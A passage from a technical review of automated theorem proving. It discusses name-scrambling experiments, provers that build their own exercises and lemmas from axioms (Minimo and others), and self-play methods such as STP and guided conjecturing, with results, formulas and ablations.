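| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | reasoning, specialized in proofs | 0.308 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing differences at least this large between noise levels if the scrambling had no effect. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the two general models lost accuracy and the three reasoning models did not. All five took longer to answer when the names were scrambled, which suggests that they had to work out from the axioms what they could otherwise have inferred from the names.

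Five runs per level could not establish a change in accuracy, but a p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that accuracy stayed the same. GPT-5's p-value was fairly close to that threshold. Partial scrambling sometimes hurt accuracy more than complete scrambling, so accuracy doesn't simply decline as names disappear.

The models might also have recognized arithmetic under its new names. Li found no answer that mentioned the original meanings, but a model could use the resemblance without writing it down. A stronger test would need axioms for a kind of mathematics that nobody has studied.

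The result still weakens the explanation that text helps mainly by teaching models to associate familiar names with familiar proofs, because scrambling the names should then have ruined all of the models. Paliwal and colleagues' much smaller prover relied more on names, losing 12.6 points on HOList when its network could no longer see variable names.

Changing the problems has a more uniform effect. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Cohen and Giunchiglia (2026) altered the statements in miniF2F to detect provers that had seen the originals, and every prover they tested lost accuracy. The loss may be due partly to memorized solutions and partly to the altered problems being harder.

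### What the text seems to supply

Knowledge of syntax is the easiest benefit of language pretraining to replace. Pretraining on code alone gave GPT-f's larger network two thirds of the gain it got from the mathematics-heavy corpus, and PACT's exercises, which contain no prose, more than made up for the loss of that corpus. A prover like DeepHOL, which picks tactics from a fixed list, hardly needs to know syntax.

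Models also seem able to learn which premise to use from a formal library. When Han and colleagues added only the exercises on next lemmas and whole proof terms, their score rose from 32.2% to 40.0%. Internet text may still help a model remember the names of thousands of lemmas, but a prover doesn't need to remember them if it can choose from a list. Li's models were given such a list, which may be one reason they worked without familiar names.

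Planning is harder to replace, and the older experiments could not detect its value. GPT-f and the PACT prover wrote proofs one step at a time without first reasoning in English. Li's models had to write a plan in ordinary language before the Lean code, and the scrambling did not affect their ability to do so. The strongest provers of 2025 and 2026 reason at great length in words, so text may contribute much more today than the 11 points it added for GPT-f.

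The figure could also be too high. GPT-f learned from a small, fixed library, and when training data is that limited, adding almost any kind of data helps prevent overfitting. A prover with millions of practice problems might need pretraining text much less. No experiment has measured how the advantage of pretraining changes as practice continues.

No one has separated the effect of the text's content from the effect of its quantity, either. GPT-f's network was pretrained on 276 billion tokens or on none, and no version was pretrained on the same amount of synthetic data. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train one network from random weights, one on synthetic data and one on web text, give all three the same compute and the same practice, and count the theorems each could prove. This would be feasible at GPT-f's scale. By the usual formula, pretraining its 700-million-parameter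 network took about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly three times NanoProof's entire budget. A single pretraining run for the models that reason in words takes hundreds of times as much compute.

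## Provers that start from axioms alone

A few small provers train without any text or supplied theorems. They start with random weights and the rules of a formal system, and generate their own practice problems. Minimo is the best known of them. These systems have shown that provers can learn this way, but so far only in very simple areas of mathematics.

### How Minimo makes its own exercises

Minimo works in a proof language that Poesia and Goodman (2022) introduced in *Peano*. In Lean, the number of valid next steps is often infinite, because a step can contain any term the user writes. Peano lists a finite number of ways to apply the axioms to what the proof has established so far, so even a network with random weights can take valid steps by picking from the list.

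Minimo uses a single transformer, the type of network behind language models, to generate conjectures and guide the search for proofs. It has 8.45 million parameters.

The network writes a conjecture piece by piece. An untrained network would produce gibberish on its own, so before each piece a program works out which continuations could still lead to a well-formed statement and blocks the rest. After "x +", for example, the network may write a number or a variable, but not an equals sign. Every conjecture is therefore well-formed from the first round, though many are false or trivial.

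Minimo then tries to prove each conjecture with Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero used, which spends most of its budget on branches that the network rates highly. If it finds a proof, it rates the difficulty of the conjecture by how unlikely the network thought that proof was:

d = −Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the network gave to step aₜ when the proof was in state sₜ. A proof of three steps with probability ½ each has a total probability of 1/8. A proof with a single step that the network rated at one in a thousand counts as much harder. Unproved conjectures don't count as hard, because they may simply be false.

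The network trains on its own conjectures, labeled by difficulty, and in the next round the program prompts it to generate hard ones. As the prover improves, old conjectures become easy, so the conjecturer has to generate harder ones that are still provable.

Most early searches fail, which would normally leave the network with little to learn from. But every step of a failed search is still a valid deduction, so whatever the search derived is a theorem, and the steps leading to it are its proof. Suppose Minimo fails to prove that a + b = b + a but derives 0 + 1 = 1 along the way. It can store the second statement as if that had been the goal, which gives the prover a proof to learn from and the conjecturer an example of a provable statement. This technique, hindsight relabelling, comes from research on reinforcement learning. Poesia and colleagues found that it made both conjecturing and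 proving significantly more efficient.

Relabelling also addresses the problem that stalled DeepHOL Zero's training when it had no hand-designed formula for suggesting premises. A prover that can learn from failed searches doesn't need a run of early successes.

### What Minimo learned

Poesia and colleagues trained Minimo separately on propositional logic, the arithmetic of natural numbers and group theory. Each run had five rounds of 200 conjectures. In all three domains, the conjectures became harder and the prover got better at proving them.

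The researchers also tested Minimo on human-written theorems it had never trained on. The logic problems came from a 1952 textbook by Stephen Kleene (the number is 35 in the paper's text but 30 in its appendix), and the arithmetic problems were ten levels of the Natural Number Game. Minimo proved more of these theorems as it trained on its own conjectures, which matters because a system trained this way could easily improve only on the problems it sets itself.

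Minimo's experiments took 288 GPU-hours. At the top speed of an A100 chip, that would be 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, slightly less than NanoProof's total. The actual figure was probably much lower, because such a small network would leave most of the chip idle. The shortage of practice is more striking, since Minimo attempted only 1,000 conjectures in each domain, about a hundredth of the number of statements NanoProof had available for practice.

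### Why proofs from axioms get too long

Minimo can't reuse the theorems it has proved, and an earlier experiment with school algebra shows how quickly this becomes a problem. Poesia and Goodman wrote axioms in Peano for arithmetic and equations, and generated exercises from five sections of Khan Academy, an educational website. A network trained by reinforcement learning solved all the problems in the first two sections, where solutions took up to six steps. In the third, where they took up to nine, it solved only trivial equations.

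Even the equation x + 1 = 2 is too hard to solve by choosing steps at random. Poesia and Goodman estimated that a program doing so would find the shortest solution about once in 10¹² attempts. If that solution has nine steps, this works out to about a 1 in 20 chance of choosing each step correctly. A student would solve the equation in three steps, by subtracting 1 from both sides, then simplifying the left side, then the right. At the same odds per step, a random search would find a three-step solution about once in 10,000 attempts.

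The program therefore built its own larger steps. It compared the solutions it had found, looked for repeated sequences and replaced the parts that differed with blanks. With the resulting tactics, some of which called others, the program learned to solve every problem in all five sections. The dependencies between tactics also gave a natural order for the problems, which largely matched Khan Academy's. A second program trained in that order learned much faster.

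People wrote the exercises in this experiment, so the program didn't start from axioms alone. But any prover that does faces the same difficulty. Even if it learns to choose well among 20 options, its chance of success shrinks with every additional step unless it can shorten its proofs.

### A library grown from three axioms

Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, built a prover that creates its own lemmas. It works in propositional logic, the logic of "if", "not", "and" and "or", and starts with three axioms:

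- Ax1: A → (B → A)
- Ax2: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
- Ax3: (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A)

The letters stand for any formulas. The only rule of inference is modus ponens (MP), which derives Y from X and X → Y.

The prover writes a proof as a sequence of actions on a stack, a pile of formulas from which it can use only the top ones. Each axiom has an action that puts a copy of it on top. MP takes the top two formulas, matches the lower one with the "if" part of the upper one, and replaces both with the conclusion. The proof that A implies A takes five actions. Each copy of an axiom has its own letters here to make the matching easier to follow.

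| Action | New formula on top of the stack |
|---|---|
| Ax1 | A → (B → A) |
| Ax1 | C → (D → C) |
| Ax2 | (E → (F → G)) → ((E → F) → (E → G)) |
| MP | (C → D) → (C → C) |
| MP | A → A |

The first modus ponens step matches E → (F → G) with C → (D → C), so E and G become C, and F becomes D. The second matches C → D with A → (B → A), so C becomes A, and D becomes B → A.

Whenever the stack holds exactly one formula, that formula is a theorem. The prover adds it to a list of future goals and trains on the actions that led to it. This relabelling, which Minimo also uses, supplies all of this prover's training data.

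After 25 rounds of practice, the prover picks some of its theorems as lemmas. It first discards any theorem that is a special case of another. For example, it would drop (A → B) → (A → B) because A → A covers it. It then ranks the rest by how reliably it can prove them again. If it has attempted a theorem n times and succeeded m times, it estimates its chance of success as

p̂ = (m + 1)/(n + 2).

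Theorems with the lowest estimates come first. Two failures in two attempts give an estimate of 1/4, while 98 failures in 98 attempts give 1/100. The second theorem ranks higher because its failures are less likely to be bad luck. The prover has reached this theorem before but can't find it again, so storing it saves the most work.

Each theorem chosen as a lemma becomes a new action, and a new network starts learning with the larger set. Over six generations, the prover added 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0 lemmas, 38 in total, and discovered tens of thousands of theorems.

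Learning can't have mattered much in the first generation. Each attempt could use at most seven actions, so with four possible actions there were at most 4⁷ = 16,384 full sequences. The prover made 204,800 attempts, enough to try them all. By the last generation it had 42 possible actions and about 230 billion possible sequences, so it needed some guidance. Ota and colleagues don't compare their network with a simple enumeration that uses the same lemmas.

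The researchers used the 30 problems from Kleene's textbook as their test. Nine of them (30%) were among the theorems the prover had discovered, although nobody had given it those problems as goals. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning effort proved seven (about 23%). But GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem, while the prover made over a million attempts in total, so the result doesn't show that the small prover is better at logic, and the researchers don't claim it does. Minimo's results on the same problems aren't comparable with the prover's either, because Minimo works in a different formal system.

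The lemmas also helped language models. GPT-4o and each version of GPT-5 proved more of the problems when the prompt included the prover's lemmas. One problem that GPT-5 had failed without them was A → (¬A → B). It succeeded with two lemmas. The first, ¬A → (A → B), is the familiar principle that anything follows from a contradiction. The second was

(A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C))),

which is the second axiom with a redundant condition D added. It looks pointless, and few people would have thought to include it. A prover that has never read anything can therefore produce theorems that a language model finds useful, at least in a system as unfamiliar as this one.

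Kasriel, Lu and colleagues (2025) chose lemmas differently in *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics*, adding a reward for useful theorems to Minimo's training. A theorem counts as useful if later proofs reuse it and having it makes other proofs more likely to succeed. The new system produced many useful theorems in Minimo's three domains, as judged both by that measure and by a language model. The language model's judgment is weak evidence, because a theorem can look useful without helping to prove anything, which is why Ota and colleagues tested their lemmas in actual proofs.

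### Learning to guess induction hypotheses

Gauthier and Urban (2025), in *Learning Conjecturing from Scratch*, gave an isolated system a harder task. Each of the 16,197 problems is to prove that two programs compute the same sequence of whole numbers. For the triangular numbers (0, 1, 3, 6, 10, ...), for example, one program adds up the numbers from 1 to x and the other computes (x² + x)/2.

The proofs need induction, and the automatic solver they used, Z3, can't do that without help. Their system therefore guesses a statement to prove by induction and leaves the rest to Z3. For the triangular numbers, it found

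x² + x = 2v(x),

where v(x) is the sum from 1 to x. This holds for 0. Going from x to x + 1 adds 2(x + 1) to both sides, so it holds for every natural number.

A brute-force search produced the first guesses, and filters removed duplicates and statements that failed on small numbers. A small neural network then learned to translate problems into useful guesses. It wrote 240 guesses per problem, Z3 ran for a fifth of a second on each set of guesses, and the network trained again on the shortest successful ones.

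| Method | Problems solved, out of 16,197 |
|---|---|
| Three standard solvers (CVC5, Vampire and Z3), 60 seconds | 2,265 |
| Brute-force guesses at the start of training | 2,506 |
| Hand-written induction rules, all runs combined | 5,079 |
| Self-learning, all runs combined | 5,565 |
| Self-learning and hand-written rules combined | 6,351 |

The self-learning system solved more than twice as many problems as the standard solvers, but the hand-written rules are a fairer comparison because they also give Z3 statements to prove by induction, such as the claim that the two programs agree on several consecutive numbers. The best single rule solved 4,064 problems with ten seconds for each. After three months of training, the self-learning system solved 486 more problems than all the rules combined, though it missed 786 that the rules solved.

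The system progressed partly by finding ideas it could reuse. One program in the set computes the sequence 1, 15, 85, in which each number is five times the previous one plus 10. The other multiplies 7 by a power of five, halves the result and rounds down, which gives 3, 17, 87. The task is to prove that each number in the second sequence is 2 more than the matching number in the first. The system found that the first sequence grows by 2w at each step, where w is 7 times the power of five. If v is the current number in the first sequence, this growth also equals 4v + 10, so w/2 equals v + 2.5, which rounds down to v + 2. The statement about growth contains none of the numbers specific to this pair, so the same pattern works for other pairs of programs. The pattern appeared in one solution when the system first used it and in 31 solutions nine rounds later.

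The problems come indirectly from people. The sequences are from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a collection of more than 350,000 sequences that people contributed from many areas of mathematics. An earlier self-learning system, also by Gauthier and Urban, generated the programs, starting from scratch and testing them against the listed numbers. Neither system trained on prose, human proofs or a language model's output, so the prover is knowledge-isolated. But people chose which sequences to record, much as they chose which theorems to include in HOL Light's library.

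The system also generates conjectures, but only as intermediate claims for problems it has been given, whereas Minimo generates the problems too.

### What these systems could prove in principle

In principle, the problems in propositional logic require no learning. A program can decide whether a formula is valid by checking every combination of true and false for its letters, and a formula with three letters has only eight combinations. Finding a proof from the three axioms is harder, but every valid formula has one, and a program that enumerates proofs would eventually find it.

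Arithmetic has no such decision procedure, but a program can still list everything that follows from a set of axioms, one deduction at a time. Learning changes only which theorems a prover reaches soon, not which it could reach with unlimited time. This matters because the number of possible theorems grows so fast. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) give the example of a program that joins every pair of statements with "and", then does the same with the results. The new statements are true if the original ones were, but none are worth knowing. Starting from ten statements, the program has about 10³² after five rounds.

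A well-designed program can prove basic theorems of arithmetic without any learning. *Generative Logic* (Sergeev, 2026) describes one that combines definitions into conjectures, discards those that fail on small numbers and tries to prove the rest. From the definition of the natural numbers, it generated 1,001 conjectures and proved 129 theorems, including that order doesn't matter in addition or multiplication. With further definitions, it also found and proved the formula for the sum of the first n numbers. A complete run, which includes a third, harder stage, takes under six minutes on a laptop.

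These theorems are at about the level of Minimo's arithmetic tests, so success in such domains is weak evidence that a prover has learned something powerful. Sergeev did restrict the search by hand, for instance by allowing at most one sum in each conjecture. He also had to supply the intermediate conjectures himself for the harder stage, a proof that every number has a unique factorization into primes.

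### How far it is to miniF2F

Minimo's domains contain no real numbers, so most of miniF2F's problems can't be stated in them. The earlier example, that ab ≤ 1 whenever a² + b² = 2, needs real numbers, an order on them and the usual laws of algebra. Someone could define all of this from more basic axioms, but the prover would then have the same trouble as in school algebra, with every simple calculation turning into a long proof.

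*MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) shows roughly how much background miniF2F requires. It translates the test into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automatic verifier, and supplies a library with 174 lemmas, including 41 on trigonometry, 28 on powers and roots, 27 on exponentials and logarithms, and 20 on complex numbers. The library has 938 lines, compared with about two million in Mathlib.

The list is short enough for a researcher to give to an isolated prover as extra axioms. The prover would no longer start from basic axioms alone, but it still wouldn't have been trained on prose. The starting point wouldn't be neutral, because the developers chose the lemmas by looking at what attempted proofs of these same problems needed. They also consider the library incomplete. Dafny's verifier does much of the routine arithmetic, and Peano has nothing comparable.

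### Which obstacles more compute could remove

All of these experiments were tiny. Gauthier and Urban trained on four old graphics cards, which could have performed at most about 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in three months. Judging by their published settings, Ota and colleagues probably used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a thousandth of NanoProof's total. More money could buy larger networks, longer searches and millions of conjectures instead of a thousand, but it is less clear whether these would help for long. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) proposes ways to generate conjectures for self-play, but they depend on a quick way to find, for any theorem, others that provers are about equally likely to prove.

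Each lemma a prover stores can shorten later proofs, but it also adds an option at every step. A library of 38 lemmas is easy to manage, and training a new network after each addition is feasible. With 10,000 lemmas, a prover would need to learn which ones suit each goal, as DeepHOL Zero did. Nobody appears to have combined that method with a library the prover built itself.

The systems in this section that learn from axioms also can't define new concepts. Ota and colleagues' prover builds formulas only from "if" and "false", and Minimo keeps the vocabulary of its axioms. In principle, a prover can do without definitions by writing everything out in basic terms, but the statements quickly become unmanageably long. If each definition mentions the previous one twice, a statement that rests on 20 layers of definitions contains about a million copies of the most basic one when written out in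 full. More compute wouldn't give these systems a way to shorten their statements, because their designs don't include one.

### Choosing what is worth proving

A prover that builds its own mathematics also has to decide what to keep. In chess, the rules say who won. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that mathematical discovery has no agreed equivalent, so it is unclear what to reward a system for when it creates a new concept or explores a new area. One measure they suggest is efficiency:

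E(P) = m(P)/l(P),

where l(P) is the length of a statement and m(P) is the total length of the statements in its simplest proof. A short theorem with a long proof scores highly, because quoting it saves the most work. *Compression is all you need* (2026) proposes a similar measure but notes that it ignores a theorem's role in the wider theory.

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) tested such measures against what mathematicians single out in Mathlib. Each test paired a theorem that contributors had listed as a main result with one from the same field that they hadn't. Choosing by the ratio of proof length to statement length was right 68.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A weighted combination of features of the statement and its proof was right 78.3% of the time. Choosing by how often later proofs used a theorem was right only 58.1% of the time, and adding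 this measure to the combination didn't improve it. This suggests that rewarding reuse, as Kasriel and colleagues did, wouldn't lead their system to the theorems that people value most, though it might still produce good lemmas for the prover's own use.

Gangloff's weights come from human choices, so a prover that used them would not be free of human influence. The influence would be small, because the model has only 15 features and needs about one number for each. A strict version would also have to drop the features that measure how unlikely a statement is under a language model.

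Another option is to learn what counts as interesting. Tsoukalas and colleagues search for a small program that scores new concepts and theorems, and use the scores to reward an exploring agent (*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, 2025). But they need a second reward to judge the scoring program, and someone still has to choose that reward.

A prover that only answers people's questions could leave the final choice of theorems to them, but it would still need some judgement to choose its practice problems and lemmas. Barkeshli and colleagues propose a demanding test for systems that work entirely alone: they must keep making new and interesting discoveries for as long as they run. As of April 2026, they knew of no system that had passed it.

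## Does self-play for provers keep improving with more compute?

Minimo ran for only five rounds of self-play, too few to show whether it would have kept improving. The longest runs on ordinary mathematics used provers that started from a language model. In the most careful of these studies, the prover was still solving new problems after 200 rounds, though its gains were shrinking, and its success depended on having target problems derived from human ones. No prover trained from scratch appears to have been tested comparably.

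### STP

Expert iteration slows down when the remaining problems are too hard. At one stage in *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), the prover made 2.5 million attempts at the 79,000 statements it had not yet proved. Only 131 attempts succeeded, or about one in 19,000, which left the network with almost nothing new to learn from.

STP (Self-play Theorem Prover) gets around this by writing easier problems for itself. A single language model acts as both conjecturer and prover. The conjecturer receives a theorem the prover has already proved and a lemma from the proof, then writes a related statement. For example, given the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, it conjectured that (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1.

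The prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and at each unproved problem in a large collection called LeanWorkbook. The conjecturer then trains on the conjectures that the prover solved in at least one but no more than a quarter of its attempts. The proof must also use the given lemma, and a filter removes inelegant statements. The prover solved at least 47% of the conjectures, so it always had new proofs to learn from.

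Dong and Ma ran 48 rounds of self-play in Lean, with 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs. By the end, their prover had solved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier result from expert iteration. Much of the rest cannot be proved, because LeanWorkbook was formalized automatically and contains many faulty statements. The researchers checked 20 of the unproved statements by hand and found that 13 were unprovable. They estimate that a perfect prover would solve between 38.7% and 68.5% of the dataset.

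STP also did better on problems outside its training collection. On miniF2F it solved 65.0% with 3,200 attempts per problem, while DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solved 54.9%. Both started from the same model, but DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. Part of STP's lead came from practising on miniF2F's validation problems; without them, it scored 61.1%. On PutnamBench, STP solved only eight of 644 problems.

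Its conjectures also tended to concentrate on certain topics even when the starting theorems were diverse, and its training was unstable, according to *LeanConjecturer* (2025). These problems matter more in longer runs.

### Adding a guide

Bailey, Wen, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied such longer runs in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They chose 3,323 hard problems and asked how many self-play could eventually solve.

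Their method uses three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the smaller version of the prover described earlier. One is the prover, which they call the solver, one is the conjecturer, and one is a guide that judges the conjectures. Each round has four steps:

1. The prover makes eight attempts at every target problem.
2. For each target that the prover has never solved, the conjecturer writes a simpler, related statement, and the prover makes eight attempts at that too.
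3. The guide scores each new statement for its relevance to the target and its clarity.
4. The prover trains on its correct proofs, skipping any problem it solved more than half the time. The conjecturer trains to write statements that earn a high reward.

The reward for a conjecture is the product of two scores:

R = R_solve × R_guide.

If the prover solves the conjecture in a share s of its attempts, then R_solve = 1 − s, so harder conjectures score higher. But R_solve is 0 if the prover never succeeds, since the statement may be false, or if the conjecture is among the easiest 30% of its round.

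The guide rates relevance from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and it notes whether any assumptions are unnecessary. If complexity is 3 or 4, R_guide is 0. Otherwise,

R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)),

where redundancy is 1 if there are unnecessary assumptions and 0 if there are none.

The conjecturer gains little reward from difficulty alone. Suppose the prover solves a conjecture in two of eight attempts, and the guide rates it 4 for relevance and 1 for complexity, with no unnecessary assumptions. Then R_solve is 0.75, R_guide is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the reward is 4.5. A harder conjecture, solved once in eight attempts, has a higher R_solve of 0.875. But if the guide rates it 2 for relevance and 2 for complexity, and it has an unnecessary assumption, R_guide is only 2 and the reward is 1.75.

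### The fitted curve

The main run generated more than six billion tokens and went through the targets over 230 times. To estimate where progress would end, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets that the prover had solved at least once:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

- C is the number of texts the models have generated, which stands in for compute.
- R(C) is the share of targets solved by that point.
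- R₀ is the share solved at the start.
- A is the asymptote, the share that the curve approaches as C grows without limit.
- C_mid is the value of C at which the prover has made half of its eventual gain.
- B sets how sharply the curve rises around that midpoint.

With the made-up values R₀ = 45%, A = 67%, C_mid = 1 million and B = 1, C_mid / C is 0.25 after four million generations, so the prover has solved 45 + 22/1.25 = 62.6% of the targets. Doubling the compute to eight million generations raises this to 64.6%, and doubling it again raises it to 65.7%, so each doubling adds about half as much as the one before.

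This type of curve always levels off, so the fit can estimate the level at which progress would stop, but not whether it would stop. Bailey and colleagues also left out the first 100,000 generations, when gains were unusually fast, because those points distorted the rest of the fit.

Refitting the curve 100 times, each time on a random half of the data, gave asymptotes with a standard deviation of 1.1%. Refitting it without the last 30% of the run lowered the asymptote by 1.6%. Both checks used a single training run, so they don't show how much the result would vary if someone repeated the experiment.

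### How much self-play added

The fitted asymptote for self-play was 67.1%, which Bailey and colleagues report as 7% higher than for reinforcement learning on the targets alone. The 7% is probably a difference in percentage points, since the reinforcement learning run had solved 59.5% of the targets after four million generations.

The measured lead is smaller than seven points. The reinforcement learning run left 1,346 targets unsolved, and self-play had solved almost 10% of these after eight million generations. Even if self-play had also solved every target that reinforcement learning did, its total would be about 63.5%, so it would lead by at most four points, with twice as many generations. The rest of the seven points comes from extrapolating the curves. Self-play still has an advantage, because it passed reinforcement learning's estimated asymptote in fewer than 80 rounds.

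After 6.3 million generations, or about 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter prover had solved more of the targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 671-billion-parameter version did with four attempts at each. However, the smaller model had made around 1,600 attempts at each target and had trained on its successes. The comparison shows that long practice on particular problems can make up for size on those problems, but not that the smaller model became the better prover in general.

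All of these scores are for problems the prover practised on. The experiment therefore resembles AlphaProof's test-time training, in which the prover also practises on variants of the problems it has to solve. A prover could improve this way for a long time without getting much better at unfamiliar mathematics.

The targets may also limit the scores. They are autoformalized, and GPT-5 mini, a general language model, removed about a third of the 5,000 candidates as unprovable. It may have missed others, which would lower the asymptote however good the prover became.

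### Self-play for verified programs

Some evidence that self-play helps on unfamiliar problems comes from a neighbouring field, program verification. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (*Propose, Solve, Verify*, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to write Rust programs together with proofs that the programs meet their specifications. A program called Verus checks the proofs. The model started with 274 specifications, mostly derived from human-written problems, then wrote new ones at chosen levels of difficulty.

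The researchers tested the prover on two sets of problems it hadn't been trained on, and compared it with a version that used expert iteration on the starting problems alone.

| Test | Attempts | Expert iteration | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 1 | 11.0% | 25.3% |
| MBPP | 10 | 31.2% | 41.5% |
| HumanEval | 1 | 11.0% | 16.2% |
| HumanEval | 10 | 20.0% | 23.1% |

Self-play was ahead in every row, but its lead was smaller with ten attempts, so some of the gain came from solving problems more reliably rather than from solving new ones. Wilf and colleagues also found that performance rose with more rounds and more generated questions. Their main experiment took about a day on eight GPUs, so it provides little evidence about much longer runs.

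### Why the targets mattered more than the guide

Bailey and colleagues removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Conjectures based on unsolved targets | Conjecturer trains | Guide | Fitted asymptote or result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | yes | yes | yes | 67.1% |
| No guide | yes | yes | no | 65.5% |
| Frozen conjecturer | yes | no | no | worse than no guide, better than reinforcement learning |
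| No targets for the conjecturer | no | yes | no | no better than reinforcement learning |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | about 60% |

The guide added 1.6 points to the asymptote. If both asymptotes have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points and their errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the guide's measured benefit is no larger than its uncertainty. The full method stayed ahead at every stage of training, which makes a small benefit plausible, but a second run of each version would be better evidence.

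The guide's effect on the conjectures is much clearer. Without it, the conjecturer eventually learned to write statements whose conclusions were several claims joined by "or". More than 80% of its conjectures had such conclusions, compared with fewer than 10% of the target problems. Conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets. A conclusion of this kind is true if any one of its claims is true, so adding claims is probably an easy way to make a problem harder while keeping it provable.

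This is an example of conjecturer collapse, in which the conjecturer is rewarded for problems that no longer help the prover improve. Without a guide, the prover had many more solvable problems to train on but solved slightly fewer targets. The number of conjectures a system proves can therefore be a poor measure of its progress.

Basing the conjectures on unsolved targets made a larger difference. The version without targets also had no guide, so the fairest comparison is with the version that lacked only the guide. That version's asymptote was more than five points above that of reinforcement learning, while the version without targets showed no gain.

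This experiment doesn't prove that a conjecturer needs human-derived targets in particular. Without them, the conjecturer received the same general instruction every time, to write an interesting theorem from a random area of mathematics. It lost a source of variety as well as direction, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. A conjecturer that chose its own long-term targets might do better.

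Freezing the conjecturer kept it from learning to write bad problems, but the prover soon learned to solve the kinds of problems the conjecturer could write. The prover then had fewer and fewer useful problems to practice on, and training became much like ordinary reinforcement learning.

There is also some evidence that individual conjectures helped the prover solve their targets. Among the last 300 targets it solved, the related conjectures became suitable for training more often as the solution approached. This could be because the conjectures helped, but a prover that was improving for other reasons would also start to solve more of the simpler, related problems shortly before it solved the target.

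### When the prover loses variety

Self-play can also stall because the prover's attempts stop varying. When Bailey and colleagues trained the prover with CISPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt with others at the same problem, its attempts soon became almost identical. Researchers call this entropy collapse.

This deprives the conjecturer of its reward, which it earns for problems that are hard but solvable. A prover that tries eight different proofs of such a problem might succeed twice. If it writes nearly the same proof eight times, it will usually succeed either every time or never, and the reward is 0 in both cases. Self-play with CISPO reached essentially the same asymptote as CISPO without a conjecturer.

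The method that worked trained the prover only on problems it solved in at most half of its attempts. In self-play, its attempts stayed varied throughout, perhaps because the conjecturer kept giving it new problems. Bailey and colleagues suggest that CISPO could also work with an explicit reward for variety.

An isolated prover whose conjecturer relies on success rates would also need some way to keep its attempts varied, because this failure isn't specific to language models.

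### What an isolated version would need

Bailey and colleagues' system depends on language models. All three of its parts start from a prover built on a language model, and its targets come from human problems that software translated into Lean. The guide learned its answer format from 2,048 examples written by GPT-4.1 mini, another language model. The researchers also wrote the guide's instructions after checking conjectures from a trial run for flaws, so the guide's standards partly reflect their judgment.

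Some of these parts would be easy to replace. The targets could be unproved theorems from a formal library, like those DeepHOL Zero practised on. A short program could measure the length of a conclusion and count its "or" clauses. It could find unnecessary assumptions by removing each one and checking whether the proof still works. It could also estimate relevance by testing whether the prover does better on the target when given the conjecture as a lemma.

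The conjecturer would be harder to replace. Even the frozen version did better than reinforcement learning, so the language model could already write useful simplifications before any self-play. A network with random weights can't do this. Minimo's method of blocking invalid symbols would make the network's statements well-formed, but wouldn't make them relevant to the target.

The compute required doesn't by itself explain why nobody has tried self-play with an isolated prover. Generating six billion tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. Even if the models had also trained on every token, the total would be about 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, slightly less than NanoProof used. An isolated prover would need additional training to reach a useful starting level, but it could also use a smaller network.

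No isolated prover appears to have a published curve of solved problems against compute. The closest results measure other things:

- Ota and colleagues report that their prover's count of discovered theorems rose over six generations, each with the same number of attempts. But every generation also had more lemmas to combine, so the count could have risen without any improvement in the network. The researchers fixed the number of new lemmas in advance, so the fall from 20 to 0 doesn't show that the prover ran out of useful ones.
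- Levine and colleagues' curve for Metamath tracks text prediction rather than proofs.

### A theory of continued growth

In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li work out conditions under which self-play would keep expanding the set of theorems a prover can prove. They represent theorems as points in a graph and link pairs that are about equally hard for every prover of a given type.

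Suppose that training gives a prover at least a 50% chance of proving each theorem it has practised. The theory requires its chance of proving any linked theorem to be at least half as high, or at least 25%. At 25% per attempt, the prover has about a 94% chance of finding a proof within ten attempts. It can then train on that proof, raise its chance on the new theorem to 50% and move on to theorems linked to that one.

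The theory has five assumptions:

1. The system starts with some theorems whose proofs it knows.
2. After training on enough theorems of some kind, the prover can reliably prove most theorems of that kind.
3. Linked theorems have similar success rates, as in the example.
4. The conjecturer can quickly find the theorems linked to any given theorem.
5. The graph is infinite and well connected, so that any finite set of theorems has plenty of links leading out of it.

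For a conjecturer that follows links at random, the last condition says that some constant κ must satisfy

deg(A) ≤ κ · |∂A|

for every finite set of theorems A. Here deg(A) adds up the number of links at each theorem in A, and |∂A| is the number of links that lead out of A.

A tree in which every theorem has four links meets this condition. A connected group of 100 theorems has 400 link ends. The 99 links inside the group account for 198 of these, leaving 202 links that lead out, so κ = 2 is enough. The same holds for larger groups. A long chain of theorems fails the condition because a stretch of any length has only two links leading out.

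Let ε be the share of its training theorems that the prover fails to learn reliably. Chen and Li prove that after t rounds, the number of theorems the prover can reliably prove is, with high probability, at least a constant times

((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t).

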